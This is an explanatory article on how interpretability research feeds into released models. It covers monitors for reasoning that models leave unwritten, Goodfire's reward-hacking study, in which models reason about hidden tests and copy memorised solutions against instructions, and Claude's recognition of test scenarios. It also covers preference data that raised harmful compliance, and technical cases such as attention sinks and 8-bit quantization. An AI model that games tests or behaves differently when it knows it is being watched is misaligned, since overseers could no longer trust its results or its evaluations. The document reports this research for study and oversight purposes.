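Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. The Anthropic team investigates incidents in which Claude misbehaved and develops monitors for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

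One of Lindsey's reasons affects software teams directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So an engineer who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it deleted a file will learn less. If the trend continues, monitors inside the model could become more useful to deployers, but only developers can run them on closed models. The team also says it is targeting unwanted actions by agents, which are very different from errors such as an invented ultrasound.

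### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A finding can reach users when it leads a developer to change the training data. Late in training, developers often use preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If doctors comparing clinical summaries tended to choose the one that looked more complete, a model trained on their choices might learn to include a scan result even when the notes contained none, though no doctor wanted it to invent anything.

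In September 2026 Ai2, the US non-profit behind the OLMo model that Ahsan and colleagues patched, described how Goodfire had investigated the side effects of preference training in Olmo 3. The training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual training examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't. It then tested whether changing the data could make the model less compliant with harmful requests while keeping the general improvements.

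Goodfire also tried to predict the effects of the data before a full training run, and found a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Training had made the model more willing to write such stories. Developers would be unlikely to write a test for this, so the example supports the claim that this kind of analysis can find changes that output tests miss. A hospital would find the method more useful if it detected a change in how a model reports patients' test results.

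Ai2's account documents the finding and the experiments well, but presents the changes as tests, not as a new version of Olmo. Ai2 gives much of the credit to openness, since it publishes the preference data, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, which let Goodfire change one part and measure the effect. The data contains hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, too many for a person to read, and the analysis showed which ones to read.

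Goodfire will now do similar work on closed models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who are meant to use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

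This is the most direct route yet from an outside interpretability team to a widely used model, but it is less than three weeks old, so there is no finding or changed product to assess. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The two companies already knew each other well. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

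Apollo Research, another of the four, has different terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but cannot ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the non-profit's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is essential. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

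Goodfire's research on reward hacking suggests what the company might do at OpenAI. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common tests for agents. Some models reasoned about hidden tests, and some copied solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. Goodfire proposes using probes to pause a training run when cheating starts and to find tasks that can't be completed honestly, so that developers can fix them. It is still researching whether using probes this way reduces cheating.

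Harvey built its legal model from Kimi K3, one of the three models. A law firm might reasonably ask whether a model that cheats on coding tests also takes shortcuts in a contract review. The firm can't tell from Goodfire's figures, because they come from other tasks and Harvey has since trained the model further.

### How attention sinks work

Research on attention sinks has clearer links to released models. An attention head gives each earlier token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

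aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The head then mixes information from the earlier tokens in these proportions. The weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. Suppose one head in the clinic's tool picks up drug names, and the text so far has four tokens, none of them part of a drug name. If each scores −2, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head passes on a mixture of irrelevant information at full strength.

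Models learn a way around this during training. Many attention heads give a high score to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink, and take almost no information from it. If a first token with a score of 3 comes before the other four, it accounts for exp(3) = 20.1 of a total of 20.6. It gets 97% of the weight and the other four share 3%, so the head contributes almost nothing.

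Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to reduce the memory that long conversations use. A serving engine keeps some data in memory for every token of a conversation, and one way to save memory is to keep only the data for the most recent tokens. When they did this with Llama-2-13B on a book of about 65,000 tokens, keeping the last 1,024, the model broke down, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) of 5,158.

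Plots of the attention weights showed that the discarded first tokens had received most of the attention. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the content of the first tokens hardly mattered as long as there were tokens in those positions.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models, which have a place for spare attention built in. Each head has its own learned number b:

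aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₖ))

With b = 3, the four irrelevant tokens again share about 3% of the weight, but the other 97% goes to no token, so the head no longer needs the first token to absorb it. This is valuable in gpt-oss because half of its layers can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which soon exclude the first token.

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI describes this design as similar to attention sinks and cites the paper by Xiao and colleagues. The citation shows that OpenAI knew of the finding, but not that the finding changed the design. OpenAI also cites a blog post by the engineer Evan Miller, who proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the formula (the same as setting b to 0) two months before Xiao and colleagues published. Miller argued mainly from the formula, though research on unusual activations had prompted his proposal.

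Alibaba's Qwen team used a different solution in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. The team added a gate that can shut off an attention head's output, and it lists fewer attention sinks among the benefits. But the team had set out to study gates in general, so it may have used knowledge of attention sinks more to explain the benefit than to design the gate.

A deployer gets a model that handles long texts with less memory, without having to know why. The method by Xiao and colleagues keeps the text fluent but doesn't recover tokens that the engine has discarded. If a patient mentioned an allergy early in a long consultation and those tokens are gone, a clinic's tool can write a readable summary that omits the allergy.

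### Outlier activations and low-precision serving

Serving engines also save memory by storing numbers less precisely. A common method divides every number in a list by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127, and later multiplies by the step size to recover an approximation of the original. The step size has to be large enough for the largest number to fit in that range.

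Suppose a list contains 0.2, −0.5 and 0.8. The rounding step is 0.8/127, or about 0.006, so rounding changes the numbers very little. If the list also contains an outlier of 60, the step becomes 60/127, or about 0.47, and the first three numbers are rounded to 0, −0.47 and 0.94.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that large language models produce unusually large values, or outliers, in the same few positions of their activation lists. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, nearly all the outliers were in six positions. Setting those positions to zero raised the model's perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to as many random positions raised it by about 0.1%. Removing the outliers would therefore badly damage the model, but they were too large to round together with the other values.

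They processed the few outlier positions at 16 bits per number and everything else at 8, which roughly halves a model's memory use with almost no loss of quality. They released the method as free software. The widely used Transformers library from the company Hugging Face soon supported it, so a hospital engineer could use the finding by changing one setting.

This case has the most complete chain of those here because the same people made the finding and built the tool. They examined activations to solve an engineering problem, and the tool works without an explanation of what the outliers do. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) later traced the outliers to attention heads that training pushes to contribute nothing, which the standard attention formula makes difficult. The same difficulty produces attention sinks. Changing the formula so that heads could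 easily contribute nothing removed most of the outliers in the paper's experiments.

Compressing a model can make it worse on rare cases without much change in its average score, so a hospital that compresses a model should repeat its own tests on the compressed version. If the model is closed, the hospital usually can't tell how precisely the provider stores the model's weights, or whether the provider has changed that precision since the last test.

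### Whether Mamba came from induction heads

Potts's example of a finding that improved models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a consultation has mentioned "Yuki Tanaka" once, an induction head makes "Tanaka" more likely after the next "Yuki". People sometimes say that this finding led to Mamba, a type of network that keeps a fixed-size running memory of the text instead of looking back at every token.

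Research on induction heads influenced Mamba indirectly. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why Mamba's predecessors were worse than attention at language. They gave small models two artificial tasks, one of which required completing a pattern as an induction head does. The older designs failed, so the researchers built H3, which could recall and compare earlier tokens.

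Gu and Dao (2023) based part of Mamba's design on H3 and reused an induction-head task. Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, still solved the task on sequences of about a million. But its main innovation, which makes what the network remembers depend on the input, also came from a separate copying task and a long line of gated networks. Researchers were testing whether networks could recall paired items well before anyone described induction heads.

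The finding about attention heads gave Mamba's designers a good test, which they could run by checking small models' outputs, without examining Mamba's activations. The design has since reached deployers through AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0, which combine Mamba layers with ordinary attention. This is a fair example of interpretability influencing a product, though Mamba might have been developed without it.

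### What a hospital or law firm can find out

The cases differ a lot in how well public documents support each link:

| Case | Finding | Decision based on it | Released product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed, from Anthropic | None shown | No change shown |
| Preference data for Olmo 3 | Detailed, with public data | Changes tested in experiments | No change shown |
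| Goodfire at OpenAI | None yet | Planned | None yet |
| Attention sinks | Published, with open models | Probable, since OpenAI cites the research | gpt-oss |
| Outlier activations | Published, with open models | Clear | Free software for 8-bit models |
| Induction heads | Published | Partial, as a test during design | Jamba and Granite 4.0 |

The path from a finding to a released model is easiest to trace when the model's weights or code are public. Anyone can inspect the gpt-oss weights and find the learned number in each attention head. If Anthropic had used a finding to change Claude's training, a customer would know only if Anthropic disclosed it.

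A hospital that read the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card could still learn that tests with invented patients may be a poor guide to how a model handles real ones, if the model can recognise artificial scenarios. Anthropic studied misbehaviour in contrived situations, not errors in summaries, so recognising a test may make no difference to hallucinations. But testing on real notes is a sensible precaution, and the hospital has other reasons to do it.

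Anthropic doesn't report in the card whether the "fake or suspicious content" feature is active when Claude invents a scan result. The hospital can't check, because it has neither the sparse autoencoder nor the activations. Anthropic also notes that it left non-English conversations and image inputs out of its alignment tests. A Munich law firm working in German, or a clinic that scans in handwritten letters, would therefore be relying on findings from a different kind of use.

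Suppose a developer found the cause of invented test results and trained it away without telling anyone. The share of sentences with a hallucination might fall from 1.5% to 1%. If the clinic's doctors checked 1,000 sentences from each version, they would expect about 15 errors before and 10 after, which could easily be chance. They would need to check about 4,000 sentences from each version for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Even then, they couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the cause, or whether the fix covered children's notes as well as adults'. They might keep running a check they no longer needed, or drop one they still needed.

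A team with open weights has more options. Anthropic compared versions of Claude partly by exaggerating the differences between them, a method called logit diff amplification. For each possible next token, it combined the two models' scores:

amplified score = new + α · (new − old)

If the old model gives the word "negative" a score of 1 and the new one gives it 2, setting α to 1 adds the difference again and produces a score of 3. The exaggerated model made more remarks about being tested, and made them earlier. It was also blunter with users. A clinic could use the same method before an upgrade to see whether a slight new tendency to report clear scans became obvious. The method requires a shared vocabulary and both models' scores for every possible token, but no activations. Providers of closed models don't normally supply those scores in full, so a clinic using one would have to ask the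 developer to run the comparison on notes like its own.
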